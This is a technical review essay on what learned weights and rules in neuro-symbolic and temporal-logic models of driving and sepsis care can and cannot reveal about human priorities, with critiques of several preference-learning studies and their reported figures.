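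*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) explains that many tasks don't contain enough information to determine the right concepts, and that researchers and users are likely to assume the concept names are correct. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the rules. In the example, exchanging "pedestrian" and "red light" leaves the rule unchanged. The paper also proves that deciding whether a set of rules is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete, so no known method can do it quickly in every case. Showing that a particular shortcut exists is easier, since it takes only one swap that leaves the rules unchanged.

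A few labels for the concepts themselves can break the symmetry. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) proposes networks that compare each input with labelled prototypes. With one labelled example per concept, its method raised the F1 score for concepts, a combined measure of missed and false detections, from 4% to 96% on one task and from 25% to 94% on another. Both tasks are synthetic, one built from handwritten digits, and street scenes are much more varied. For a risk model with a camera, the equivalent check is to have people label pedestrians and red lights separately in some of the images, and to compare those labels with the network's concepts before interpreting the weights.

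## Models fitted to recorded driving and patient records

A learned weight can show someone's priority only if the data contain evidence of that priority. Recordings of people at work are the most plentiful source of data, because test cars and hospitals collect them anyway. Models fitted to these recordings often predict well, but it is harder to tell whether the fitted parameters reflect the people, their situations, or the fitting method.

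### Recorded driving

In *Learning a Risk-Aware Trajectory Planner from Demonstrations Using Logic Monitor*, Li, DeCastro and colleagues report that LogicRiskNet, trained only on demonstrations and tested on a real-world driving dataset, accurately mimics how experts handle risk. They also claim that the network can explain which risk measures matter to the human, but accurate mimicry does not establish this. Suppose the recorded drivers dropped back whenever a neighbouring car drifted out of its lane, and drifting cars had usually slowed down as well. A model could give the most weight to either "the neighbour stays in its lane" or "the neighbour keeps its speed" and plan much the same trajectories. Finding out which one mattered to the drivers would require drives in which a neighbour drifted without slowing or slowed without drifting.

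The same caution applies to the later journal article, *Learning an interpretable logic monitor for risk-aware and socially-compliant trajectory planning*, which appeared online in the International Journal of Robotics Research in November 2025. Even a good fit wouldn't show that drivers considered the nuances the article assumes they did.

*FLoRA* uses NuPlan driving recordings from Singapore, Pittsburgh, Boston and Las Vegas. Xiong, Eappen and Jagannathan wrote 63 predicates for conditions, such as approaching a stop sign, and 20 for actions, such as stopping. They used a language model to help design the predicates and checked the final ones by hand. Training then combined the predicates into 124 rules of the form "if these conditions hold, the car does this".

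Three rules turned up in almost every experiment:

- The car stays in the drivable area.
- If the time to collision stays safe, the car keeps its acceleration comfortable.
- If the car exceeds the speed limit, it overtakes at some point.

In scenarios with little overtaking, the third rule sometimes shrank to "keep to the speed limit". This may be because drivers there had few occasions to use the exception for overtaking, so it does not show that they were stricter about speeding.

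FLoRA's internal weights select operators, such as "and" rather than "or", so they aren't priorities in either sense. Its thresholds are closer to what an expert might state. The table compares FLoRA's learned limits for comfortable acceleration, in m/s², with limits from a user study.

| Direction | User study | Learned mean | Standard deviation over five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 1.23 | 1.10 | 0.21 |
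| Backward | 1.13 | 1.05 | 0.12 |
| Left | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| Right | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.51 |

The means are close to the study's values. Xiong and colleagues attribute the spread to differences between driving environments, such as Boston's narrow streets and Las Vegas's wide boulevards. But if all five runs used the same drives, differences between cities can't fully explain it. For acceleration to the right, a run one standard deviation from the mean would give a limit of about 0.4 or 1.5, so that run alone would give a very different idea of what drivers find comfortable.

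The thresholds also depend on a training setting. The training data contains only good drives, so a formula that accepts everything fits perfectly. To prevent this, each training step tightens the thresholds slightly and pushes the network towards joining conditions with "and". In scenarios where the car follows another, removing either of these adjustments left only trivial rules. With a tightening step one-tenth of the chosen size, 40% of the rules were trivial. Xiong and colleagues argue that the demonstrations protect any rule that captures important behaviour. But each threshold still settles where the influence of the data balances the tightening, whose strength a modeller chose.

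Xiong and colleagues then tested the rules in simulation. An existing planner called PDM proposed 15 trajectories, the learned rules selected one, and NuPlan scored the resulting drive from 0 to 1 on safety, rule compliance, progress and comfort. They compared the learned rules with PDM's expert-written rules and with a neural network that scores trajectories. Val14 is the set of scenarios on which PDM's developers originally tested their rules.

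| Scenarios | Other road users | Expert rules | Neural network | FLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | follow the recording | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| All | react to the car | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.93 |
| Val14 | follow the recording | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Val14 | react to the car | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| Near vulnerable road users | follow the recording | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.93 |
| Near vulnerable road users | react to the car | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.87 |

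The learned rules clearly beat the neural network, but their lead over the expert rules is small. When the others followed the recording, the learned rules did better than the expert rules in five of the nine scenario types, tied in two and did worse in two. When the others reacted, they did better in six, tied in two and did worse in one, which was near vulnerable road users, such as pedestrians, where a risk model matters most. (The paper's text and table swap the counts for these two settings.) The lead was larger with some other planners. With one that samples combinations of acceleration and time, the learned rules scored 0.89 and the expert rules 0.83 when the others followed the recording.

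The scorer also received the next four seconds of the other cars' movements, which a car on the road would have to predict. A better result means only that the resulting drives score higher on NuPlan's metric. Experts could still disagree with the learned rules or with the metric.

### Recorded results

The Monza experiment in *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic* is trained on the finishing orders of the 2021, 2022 and 2024 races. These data are even further removed from preferences, because nobody chose the orders. A weight fitted to them can describe what is associated with finishing well, but not what a driver or team prefers.

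The weights are uncertain even as a description of success. With only finishers included, the optimised weights ordered 84.97% of pairs correctly in the 2025 race. As a baseline, the researchers drew 1,000 random sets of weights and kept the best, and over 1,000 repetitions this averaged 84.8%, with a standard deviation of 1.3 points. Many different sets of weights may therefore predict about equally well, and the published order of importance would be convincing only if those sets gave the same order. With non-finishers included, the optimised weights beat the baseline more clearly, by 81.05% to 76.6%, but the baseline varied by almost 10 points.

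The pit-stop rule shows how a weight's label can mislead. The formula is

eventually (pit time > 0 implies pit time ≤ 30 s)

The researchers wanted this formula to capture efficient pit stops. But a lap without a stop has a pit time of zero, which satisfies the condition with the largest possible margin, and the "eventually" operator scores each car by its best lap. If every lap has the same weight, all cars with at least one stop-free lap get the same robustness, however slow their stops were. If the weights differ between laps, robustness can depend on when a car stopped, but it is still a poor measure of efficiency.

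### Patient records

Hospital records mix patients' outcomes with doctors' decisions, because doctors treat patients while the illness progresses. Many temporal logic studies use MIMIC, a public collection of intensive-care records from a hospital in Boston, and focus on sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. They often predict low urine output, a sign that the circulation is failing.

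*Temporal Logic Point Processes* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2020) introduced the models described earlier, in which weighted rules set the rate of events. Later methods also search for the rules. The program in *Explaining Point Processes by Learning Interpretable Temporal Logic Rules* alternates between generating candidate rules and evaluating them. Doctors then verified and improved the rules it found, and the model with the revised rules predicted the timing and type of symptoms better than earlier methods. The method in *Neuro-Symbolic Temporal Point Processes* (Yang, Yang and colleagues) learns the rules and weights together by gradient descent.

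In *Learning Temporal Rules from Noisy Timeseries Data* (2022), doctors defined low, normal and high for each vital sign. A program then searched the records of 2,023 sepsis patients for rules that predict normal urine output, and the doctors confirmed that it had found important explanatory variables. The paper calls the rules "observed facts" and says that they aren't treatment rules, because they don't include any drugs.

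In *Reinforcement Logic Rule Learning for Temporal Point Processes* (2023), experts reviewed the learned rules and suggested revisions. One rule links low sodium, low chloride and high creatinine (a sign of poor kidney function) to low urine output. Other rules include drugs, such as one predicting that urine output returns to normal in a patient who receives phenylephrine and norepinephrine, which raise blood pressure.

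*Logic-Logit* (2026) instead predicts the doctors' decisions, using learned weighted rules for which drug a doctor chooses for a sepsis patient. One rule for giving packed red blood cells requires a diastolic blood pressure of at most 57 mmHg and a mean pressure of at most 56. The paper interprets its rules for this treatment together as a sign of severe blood loss. But blood pressure also falls in septic shock without any bleeding, so the rule on its own doesn't show what the doctor was responding to. The diastolic limit is also redundant, because diastolic pressure is never higher than mean pressure, which the rule already limits to 56.

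What a weight describes depends mainly on what the model predicts.

| Predicted event | Example | What the weight describes |
|---|---|---|
| A symptom, from signs and test results | Low urine output after low sodium, low chloride and high creatinine | How strongly the findings predict the symptom in patients who received this hospital's care |
| A recovery, from signs and drugs | Normal urine output after phenylephrine and norepinephrine | The drugs' effect, mixed with the doctors' reasons for giving them |
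| A doctor's choice | Packed red blood cells at low blood pressure | Prescribing across many doctors, including protocols and available supplies |

The disease influences all three, but none of the weights describes the disease alone. Even a rule that contains only test results depends on medical practice, since the record has a result only if someone ordered the test.

Drug weights are especially easy to misread because doctors give strong drugs to the sickest patients. Suppose a drug raises everyone's chance of recovery by 20 percentage points, and doctors give it to 100 of 1,000 moderately ill patients and 900 of 1,000 severely ill ones. Severely ill patients then make up 90% of the treated group and 10% of the untreated group.

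| Patients | Recover with the drug | Recover without it |
|---|---|---|
| Moderately ill | 60 of 100 (60%) | 360 of 900 (40%) |
| Severely ill | 270 of 900 (30%) | 10 of 100 (10%) |
| All | 330 of 1,000 (33%) | 370 of 1,000 (37%) |

A model that ignores severity would learn that the drug makes recovery less likely. Adding severity to the rule would fix this, but a doctor may notice signs of severity that never enter the record. *Unveiling Latent Causal Rules* (2024) presents its rules for low urine output, from 4,074 sepsis patients, as causal. This assumes that the model has accounted for such differences between patients.

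A model of drug choice comes closest to describing clinicians, but it usually pools many of them. If half the doctors always transfuse at a certain blood pressure and the other half never do, the pooled model predicts a transfusion half the time, so the doctors would wrongly appear undecided.

A learned rule's weight does not show whether the rule is medically correct. *Interpretable Hybrid-Rule Temporal Point Processes* (2025) lists learned rules with their weights and marks each as correct or incorrect. On stroke data, a comparison method called TELLER gave its highest weight, 0.73, to a rule that a high temperature leads to deep unconsciousness, which the paper marks as incorrect. Two correct rules had weights of only 0.28 and 0.14. In another list, all ten rules are marked correct, with weights from 1.55 down to 0.008. Slow blood clotting, measured by two different tests, appears in seven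 of these ten rules, so no single weight shows how important it is. One of the seven also includes a high anion gap (a measure of acid in the blood), and another includes a low one.

### From behaviour to priorities

Even an accurate description of one person's behaviour may not reveal their priorities. Suppose three drivers each follow another car at 30 m/s and keep a gap of 60 m. They all react in one second, and the car ahead can brake at 8 m/s².

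The first driver's car also brakes at 8 m/s², so the safe-distance equation for traffic law requires 30 m, but she is cautious and likes to keep twice that. The second driver's car brakes at only about 5.2 m/s², so he needs 60 m and keeps just that. The third stays two seconds behind out of a habit learned years ago.

| Driver | Gap at 30 m/s | Gap at 15 m/s | Gap at 30 m/s if the car reacts in 0.4 s |
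|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 60 m | 30 m | 24 m |
| Poor brakes | 60 m | 22.5 m | 42 m |
| Habit | 60 m | 30 m | 60 m |

Motorway recordings can't distinguish these three drivers. Recordings from slower roads would be enough to identify the one with poor brakes, but the other two keep the same gap as each other at every speed. Telling caution from habit requires changing the situation, for example by fitting both cars with automatic braking that reacts in 0.4 seconds. A model fitted to the motorway recordings alone, assuming that every car brakes at 8 m/s², would give all three drivers the same weight, but that weight would reflect how much the driver values a safe gap for only one of them.

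Inverse reinforcement learning, a close relative of inverse optimal control, faces this problem in general. It is an attempt to infer a person's reward, a number for how good each situation or action is to them, on the assumption that they act to collect as much reward as possible. In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell described the full set of rewards that make a given behaviour optimal. A reward of zero everywhere is always in the set, because every behaviour is then equally good. Ng and Russell therefore proposed sensible criteria for the modeller to add, such as favouring rewards under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by a wide margin.

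Rewards that fit the same driving records equally well can look very different. Suppose we add 5 points when a car enters a crosswalk and subtract 5 when it leaves. Every drive that goes all the way across the crosswalk has the same total as before, so the best way to drive doesn't change. But someone looking only at the points for entering might conclude that the driver enjoys being on crosswalks.

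*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) works out how much ambiguity different kinds of data leave. If people always take the best action, their behaviour shows which action is best but not by how much. If they sometimes make mistakes, and worse actions are rarer by a known formula, the frequencies of their actions also show how much better one action is than another. Two kinds of ambiguity remain even then, one of which covers changes like the crosswalk points.

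The other matters more for risk. Suppose a manoeuvre has a 1% chance of causing a collision. One reward function might subtract 100 points for a collision and nothing otherwise, while another subtracts 1 point whenever the driver makes the manoeuvre. The expected loss is 1 point under both, so they predict the same behaviour. A driver who fears collisions would therefore act the same as one who merely dislikes the manoeuvre until the chance of a collision changed.

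The formula for mistakes is an assumption. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann (2018) treat behaviour as the result of two unknowns, what people want and how they turn their wants into actions. If a driver keeps a 60 m gap, for example, three accounts fit his behaviour perfectly. He might want that gap and act rationally, he might want to be as close as possible and always do the opposite of what he wants, or he might want nothing in particular and act by reflex.

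Choosing the simplest account doesn't solve this. Armstrong and Mindermann show that extreme accounts like these are about as simple as any account that fits. A more realistic account, in which the driver wants to be safe but misjudges distances, may well be more complicated. Someone therefore has to add assumptions about how people go wrong, which behaviour alone can't supply.

A person's attitude to risk is also unknown. Lazzati and Metelli, in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, note that most inverse reinforcement learning assumes people are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about the average outcome. Suppose a driver accepts a one-minute delay to avoid a one-in-a-thousand chance of a crash. Under a risk-neutral model, her choice implies that a crash is at least 1,000 times as bad for her as the delay. But she might consider it only 500 times as bad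 and be averse to risk. Lazzati and Metelli add a learnable utility function to represent such attitudes, but it helps only if the data contain choices that distinguish the two explanations.

### What fixed rules and assumptions can recover

Expert rules exclude many of the odder explanations. A weighted STL model with positive weights can't represent a driver who wants nothing, or one who wants to get as close to pedestrians as possible. It also has no term for crosswalk points unless someone writes one. The rules are outside knowledge about what people want on the road, the kind of assumption Armstrong and Mindermann say is necessary. This leaves mostly the thresholds and weights to be inferred, subject to the limits on scale and on rules that never set the score.

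But a wrong explanation can look more certain when fewer explanations are available. If a formula assumes good brakes, none of the candidate explanations is correct for a driver with poor brakes. Fitting might still return one precise weight for that driver, and more recordings of the same kind would make the weight more precise without correcting it.

In *Learning Temporal Logic Formulas from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, Chou, Ozay and Berenson learn linear temporal logic formulas from successful but possibly imperfect demonstrations. They explicitly assume that the demonstrator tries to minimise some quantity, such as the length of the path, while satisfying the formula. A detour is then evidence of a rule, because an efficient person wouldn't take it unless a rule required it.

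For example, suppose a car's direct path would pass 1.2 m from a pedestrian. The driver moves x metres aside, at a cost of x², to keep a minimum gap of c metres. We don't know c, but we see the car pass at 2 m, so x = 0.8. If the driver is minimising the cost, two of the standard conditions for an optimum (the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions) are

2x = λ

λ(1.2 + x − c) = 0

Here λ measures how strongly the rule pushes the car away from its lowest-cost path. The first equation gives λ = 1.6. Because λ isn't zero, the bracket in the second equation must be zero, so c = 2. One drive is enough to determine the threshold. Without the assumption about cost, any minimum gap up to 2 m would fit that drive.

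If the same driver passes at 2.1 m on another day, no value of c satisfies the equations for both drives. Chou and colleagues therefore turn the equations into penalties and look for the value of c with the smallest total penalty, while still requiring every demonstration to satisfy the rule. Here the best value remains 2 m, and the second drive adds a penalty of 0.18.

The answer depends on using the right cost function. If the driver was simply heading for the middle of a lane 0.8 m to the side, the cost would be (x − 0.8)², λ would be zero, and the first drive would again fit any threshold up to 2 m. The method can learn unknown parameters of the cost function together with the formula, but a modeller must choose which considerations the function can include.

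Learning a formula's logical structure also requires stronger assumptions than learning its thresholds. To learn where a condition holds, Chou and colleagues assume that small changes can't improve the demonstrator's movements, but the demonstrator may choose any sequence of steps that completes the task. To learn the logical structure, they also assume that the demonstrator chose a good sequence. Otherwise, if someone visits the storeroom first out of habit, the program might learn a formula that requires it. Under what they call mild assumptions, the method returns the shortest formula consistent with the demonstrations, if there is one, but that formula may differ from the one the demonstrator had in mind.

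They tested the method in simulation on a robot arm and a quadrotor, and then on a physical arm. In one delivery task, the arm has to put soup in an open box, deliver it without tilting it, and then deliver crackers. A formula can capture that order and the ban on tilting, but it doesn't specify how much spilled soup the demonstrator would accept for a faster delivery.

A readable formula at least lets people correct the result. In *Interpretable Imitation Learning via Generative Adversarial STL Inference and Control*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) infer an STL formula from expert demonstrations and use it to train a policy in simulation. A person can then adjust the formula by hand and retrain the policy for a new situation. If the formula included a demonstrator's habit as a rule, an expert who noticed could delete that rule.

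In *Learning from Demonstrations using Signal Temporal Logic* (Puranic, Deshmukh and Nikolaidis, 2021), the user sets the priorities, rather than having them inferred from behaviour, by drawing a graph of which rules must hold before others. Each rule's weight is the total number of rules minus the number that come before it. If the gap and speed rules both come before a comfort rule, the weights are 3, 3 and 1. A further calculation turns these into shares of about 47%, 47% and 6%. The program ranks the demonstrations by their weighted robustness, so it can give good drives more influence than careless ones without changing the user's order of rules. The user chooses only that order, and the calculation determines that the gap rule counts about seven times as much as the comfort rule.

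## Experiments in which people choose between behaviours

Recordings show what drivers did in whatever situations arose. In a choice experiment, the researcher designs both options, so one car can keep a wider gap and the other a lower speed while everything else stays the same. A person's choice is then direct evidence of how they weigh one rule against the other.

### Lawful drives at a stop sign and a crosswalk

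Karagulle and colleagues (2024) ran a pilot study with two simulated scenes: a car approaching a stop sign, and a car nearing a crosswalk while a pedestrian crosses. Each scene had eight participants aged 25 to 35. The paper doesn't describe them as driving experts. The researchers simulated 100 drives per scene, all of which obeyed the traffic rule, and made 50 pairs from them. The two drives in each pair differed enough for people to tell them apart. Participants chose the drive they preferred.

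The original stop-sign formula requires a speed of exactly zero. A car can meet that requirement but can't exceed it, so every lawful drive would score 0 under any weights. Karagulle and colleagues therefore replaced "speed = 0" with a flag that equals plus infinity when the car is stationary and minus infinity when it isn't. The flag determines whether a drive is lawful, and the other parts of the formula rank the lawful drives. As a result, the weights can't show how much a participant cares about the full stop itself.

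For each participant, the researchers fitted the weights to 35 pairs and tested them on the other 15, using ten random splits. They compared weighted STL with two standard methods: a support vector machine, which looks for a boundary between preferred and rejected options, and the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for the probability of each choice. Both standard methods summarised each drive by five frequency bands and the unweighted robustness. The table gives the average share of pairs each method predicted correctly.

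| Method | Stop sign, fitted pairs | Stop sign, new pairs | Crosswalk, fitted pairs | Crosswalk, new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted STL, best of 1,000 random sets of weights | 81.2% | 77.0% | 91.5% | 91.4% |
| Weighted STL, gradient method | 80.2% | 72.4% | too slow | too slow |
| Bradley–Terry | 82.7% | 75.7% | 88.4% | 88.4% |
| Support vector machine | 78.9% | 76.7% | 88.3% | 88.7% |

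Eight people each judged 50 pairs per scene, giving 400 answers for each scene. Weighted STL's lead over the support vector machine amounts to about one more correctly predicted answer out of 400 at the stop sign and eleven more at the crosswalk. The study is decent evidence that using a readable formula sacrifices little or no accuracy, but weak evidence about the weights, since a support vector machine with no weights on rules predicts almost as well.

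Participants answered the stop-sign questions twice, so the researchers could measure how consistent they were. On new pairs, all the methods were less accurate for less consistent participants. Some of this inaccuracy is unavoidable. Suppose someone gives the same answer both times for 80% of pairs, and each answer has the same independent chance e of being a mistake. Then (1 − e)² + e² = 0.8, which gives e ≈ 0.11, so even a model with exactly the right weights would match only about 89% of the answers. An accuracy of 77% is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how consistent the participant was.

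### The safety test

Karagulle and colleagues also tested whether each method would rank a lawful drive above an unlawful one. They trained each method on one participant's stop-sign answers and, for the test, paired 100 simulated violations with lawful drives. After training on lawful pairs only, weighted STL ranked the lawful drive first in 100% of cases, Bradley–Terry in 40% and the support vector machine in 31%. Adding 50 mixed pairs to the training data raised Bradley–Terry to 87% and the support vector machine to 100%.

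The 100% result follows from soundness rather than training, so untrained random weights would have achieved it too. The standard methods had the unweighted robustness among their inputs, and its sign alone separates the two groups. But their training data contained no pair in which that sign distinguished the two behaviours.

The test doesn't show how the fitted weights rank one violation against another, and product weights can rank them contrary to the person's preference. In the earlier training example, a person chose drive A, which had the wider gap, and two training steps produced a gap weight of 0.66 and a speed weight of 1.23. Under those weights, a car that comes 1 m too close scores −0.66, and a car that exceeds the speed limit by 1 m/s scores −1.23. The fitted model therefore gives a smaller penalty for coming too close, even though the person wanted more room. Choices between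 lawful drives can't reveal this problem because no participant judged a violation.

### Strength and consistency in the Bradley–Terry model

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published their model in 1952. It gives each option a score u and sets

probability of choosing A over B = e^(u of A) / (e^(u of A) + e^(u of B))

Only the difference between the scores matters. With equal scores, each behaviour has a 50% chance of being chosen, and with a difference of 1, the higher-scoring behaviour has a 73% chance. To learn people's priorities, modellers usually make the score a weighted sum of measured features and pick the weights that make the observed answers most probable.

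Suppose the features are the two margins at the crosswalk, and one person's weights are 2 per metre of gap and 1 per m/s of speed. Drive A, with margins of 3 m and 1 m/s, scores 7. Drive B, with margins of 1.5 m and 3 m/s, scores 6. The model predicts that this person picks A 73% of the time. A second person has the same priorities but pays less attention, and picks A only 62% of the time. The best-fitting weights for the second person are about 1 and 0.5. Someone comparing the weights might conclude that the second person cares half as much about both rules, when the two people differ only in how consistently they answer.

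The data can't separate how much a person cares from how consistently they choose, because the formula contains only the product of the two. Repeating the questions doesn't help by itself, since a person who is close to indifferent changes answers between rounds, just as an inconsistent person does. If a person always picks A, no weights fit best, because the fit keeps improving as the weights grow. Doubling the weights from 2 and 1 raises the predicted probability of A from 73% to 88%, and doubling them again raises it to 98%. The published size of the weights then depends on when the program stopped or how heavily it penalised large weights.

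The ratio of the weights avoids this problem as long as inattention affects all the features equally. Both people above would give up 1 m of gap for 2 m/s of speed. A report can therefore include the trade-off rate and leave out the size of the weights.

Pooling people adds a further complication, because a divided group looks undecided, as with the doctors' prescriptions.

### A crowd's choices and the experts' order

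The largest of these datasets comes from *The Reasonable Crowd* (Helou, Dusi and colleagues, 2021), in which 65 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, compared pairs of videos. Each pair showed a simulated car going through the same scene in two ways, and the workers picked the more reasonable one. They gave 40,560 answers on 1,682 pairs, or about 24 per pair. The workers were ordinary drivers rather than specialists. All of them had driven more than 20,000 miles in North America and had passed a test on easy pairs, which helps to screen out careless answers.

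The specialists wrote 14 rules on matters such as collisions, clearance and lane keeping, and arranged them in a rulebook without seeing the crowd's answers. The highest-ranking rule that either car breaks decides the comparison, and the car that violates it less wins. The rulebook left 118 pairs undecided, and a small decision tree fitted to the data settled those.

Helou and colleagues compared the rulebook with models fitted to the crowd's choices. One was logistic regression on the differences between the two drives' violations, which amounts to a Bradley–Terry model with a weight for each rule. Another was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees and is accurate but hard to interpret. The table shows how often each matched the crowd's verdict.

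| Model | All pairs | At most 60% of votes on one side | Over 90% of votes on one side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 82.3% | 60.9% | 93.3% |
| Logistic regression | 79.1% | 54.3% | 90.4% |
| Experts' rulebook with decision tree | 78.4% | 57.4% | 86.8% |
| Decision tree alone | 76.4% | 56.5% | 86.4% |

The median worker agreed with the crowd's verdict 84.1% of the time, so the models come close to a typical worker. Helou and colleagues derived this verdict by using the votes to fit a Bradley–Terry score to every drive and labelling the higher-scoring drive in each pair as the better one. The models learned from these labels, which did not record how divided the crowd was, so a vote of 8 to 6 could produce the same label as a vote of 14 to 0.

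Logistic regression represents priorities as trade-off rates, and the rulebook represents them as a strict order. Their accuracies differ by less than one percentage point, well within the variation between test runs, so overall accuracy can't show which kind of priority the crowd workers had. Individual pairs are more informative, but some suggest trade-offs and others suggest a strict order. In one pair, the first car passed much too close to a vehicle on its right, while the second strayed slightly onto the wrong side of the road, which breaks a higher-ranking rule. All 14 workers who judged the pair chose the second car, as if a small breach of an important rule mattered less than a large breach of a minor one. In another pair, one car hit a pedestrian or cyclist and the other hit a vehicle. Of 34 workers, 29 chose the collision with the vehicle, which the rulebook also ranks as better,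 whereas logistic regression and the random forest predicted the opposite choice.

A weight that ranks hitting a person below hitting a car clearly doesn't reflect the priorities of the specialists or the crowd. About 14% of the pairs contained a collision, so a lack of examples doesn't fully explain the error. Helou and colleagues mention that the videos didn't always show clearly whether a collision had occurred.

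They also warn that people find it hard to judge speed and comfort from a simulation. This can change the ratio between the fitted weights, which inattention alone would not do. If workers can see the gap but can't tell 5 m/s from 7 m/s, their choices hardly depend on speed, and the fitted speed weight shrinks towards zero while the gap weight doesn't. The same workers might put speed first at a real crosswalk.

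In *ScenicRules*, Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026) reused the crowd's answers to test their own rulebook, which sorts rules into groups and ranks the groups. The rulebook agreed with the crowd on 80.9% of pairs. Agreement rose to 86.0% when each of the 92 scenes could have its own order of groups, and they conclude that people's priorities depend on context. Part of the gain may be an artefact, because the 86.0% appears to come from the same pairs that were used to choose the orders. With the safety-critical group fixed at the top, the other four groups can be arranged in 24 orders, and a scene has only about 18 pairs on average. Choosing the best of 24 orders for so few pairs would raise the score even if the crowd applied one order everywhere.

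One scene shows how a missing rule can look like a change of priority. Several pedestrians walk up close to the car. Under the default order, the car should swerve to restore the clearance, but most workers wanted it to hold its course, so the best-fitting order for this scene puts predictable driving above clearance. Chang and colleagues suggest that the workers were considering who had caused the problem, since the pedestrians had approached the car. None of the rules covers responsibility, so the fitting procedure could match the workers' choices only by changing the order.

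Their most telling result for anyone who reads explanations off such a model is that a small change of definition altered the explanations far more often than the choices. They first classified nearby vehicles as in front, left or right according to the car's future path, and then according to the direction it was facing. Agreement with the crowd rose only from 81.0% to 81.6%, and the drive the model preferred changed in 23 pairs, but the rule that decided the comparison changed in 251. So in at least 228 pairs the two versions made the same choice for different reasons, and the crowd's answers can't show which reason the workers had.

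### Finding the best weights

The 2024 driving study tried 1,000 random sets of weights and kept the best, so better ones may exist. *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic* rewrites the search so that a standard solver can look for the weights that order the most pairs correctly and, given enough time, prove that no others do better.

The obstacle is multiplication. In always[0, 5] (gap ≥ 2 and speed ≤ 8), the calculation multiplies the gap margin at two seconds by the gap weight and again by the weight for that second. Solvers handle sums of unknowns far better than products, and logarithms turn one into the other:

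ln(moment weight × gap weight × margin) = ln(moment weight) + ln(gap weight) + ln(margin)

The margin is known from the recording, so the solver only has to find the logarithms of the weights. Because a larger number always has a larger logarithm, every minimum, maximum and ranking stays the same. For drives A and B, with the gap weight fixed at 1 and v standing for the logarithm of the speed weight, the scores become

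ln(score of A) = min(1.10, v)

ln(score of B) = min(0.41, 1.10 + v)

A ranks first when v exceeds 0.41, which corresponds to a speed weight above 1.5, as before. The solver represents each minimum with yes-or-no variables that show which entry is smallest. This gives a mixed-integer linear program, a common type of problem for which good software exists.

Negative margins have no logarithm, so structural pruning has to come first. For drive C, which breaks only the gap rule, pruning drops the speed rule, and the remaining margins all have the same sign. For a drive that breaks the formula, the program takes logarithms of the violations' sizes and swaps minimum and maximum, because the largest violation is the worst one.

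The paper tests the method on nearly the same simulated robot task that Mehdipour and colleagues used, which includes a choice between regions A and B. The researchers drew ten random sets of weights, generated a path from each, and grouped the paths into five pairs. They wrote three sets of preferences: an original, a copy with one answer reversed, and a copy with all five reversed. Each set led to a different path, which shows that the method responds to the answers. But no person gave those answers. Also, if the formula uses one reading per second, it has more than sixty weights, and five comparisons leave most of them undetermined.

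Versions of the paper report different figures for the Monza races. The version below starts the solver from the best of 10,000 random sets of weights and stops it after four hours. It also begins the pit-stop rule with "always" instead of "eventually", so when all laps have equal weights, a car's slowest stop determines its margin. This is closer to the intended meaning. The 2023 race is missing because a false start shortened it.

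| Cars | Method | Races used for fitting | 2025 race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finishers only | Random search, average | 86.7% | 82.5% |
| Finishers only | Solver | 92.9% | 81.7% |
| All cars | Random search, average | 81.2% | 78.8% |
| All cars | Solver | 85.3% | 85.3% |

With only finishers included, the solver fits the old races six points better than random search but predicts the new race slightly worse. With all cars included, it predicts the new race better, but random search's results vary so much (a standard deviation of 10.4 points) that one race is weak evidence. A better search removes only one doubt about fitted weights, which is that the program missed the best ones.

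The paper nevertheless suggests that teams could use the weights' order of importance to improve their race strategies. It also calls the experiment a proof of concept that isn't meant to provide insights into Formula 1, which is the safer way to interpret the experiment.

### Planting priorities and recovering them

A real participant's true weights are unknown, so the driving study and the Monza experiment had to judge their weights by how well they predict. A recovery test avoids this by using simulated participants whose weights the researcher has chosen:

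1. Plant a set of weights, such as 1 for the gap and 2 for speed.
2. Have a program answer the study's own questions with those weights, slipping about as often as people do.
3. Fit the model to the answers alone.
4. Compare the fitted weights with the planted ones, and repeat for many different sets.

The two earlier questions, A against B and D against E, show why checking the recovered weights differs from testing predictions. With the planted weights above, the simulated person picks A and E, but so does anyone with a speed weight between 1.5 and 5. A program that returned a speed weight of 4.5 would predict both choices correctly, even though that weight is more than twice the planted value.

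A harder version would give the simulated people a concern that the formula leaves out, such as a dislike of hard braking, and measure how much it distorts the other weights. Neither the 2024 study nor the robot experiment compares fitted weights with known ones. The paths in the robot experiment came from known weights, but the researchers compared the resulting paths rather than the weights.

In *Automata Learning of Preferences over Temporal Logic Formulas from Pairwise Comparisons*, Rahmani and Fu (2025) did run a recovery test, though for a strict order instead of weights. Their example is a robot bee that pollinates tulips, daisies and orchids. In the preference to be recovered, visiting tulips and then at least one other flower ranks highest, and visiting no flowers, only daisies or only orchids ranks lowest. Visiting only tulips ranks in between, as does visiting two kinds of flower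 starting with daisies or orchids, and the imagined supervisor can't rank these two outcomes against each other.

The Bradley–Terry model can't represent incomparability. It gives every option a score, so it treats two options that a person can't compare as equally good, with a 50% chance of choosing either. Rahmani and Fu let people answer that one option is better, that the two are equally good, or that they are incomparable. Their program has to infer both the goals and their order from these answers. It stores the result as an automaton, a simple machine that reads a sequence of events step by step and ends in a state with a rank.

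They generated random sequences of flower visits, used the planted preference to supply the answers, and checked whether the program recovered the planted automaton exactly. Each entry below is the number of successes in ten attempts.

| Sequences | Each compared with a third of the others | Each compared with half of the others |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 3 | 3 |
| 200 | 6 | 9 |
| 400 | 4 | 10 |
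| 700 | 9 | 10 |

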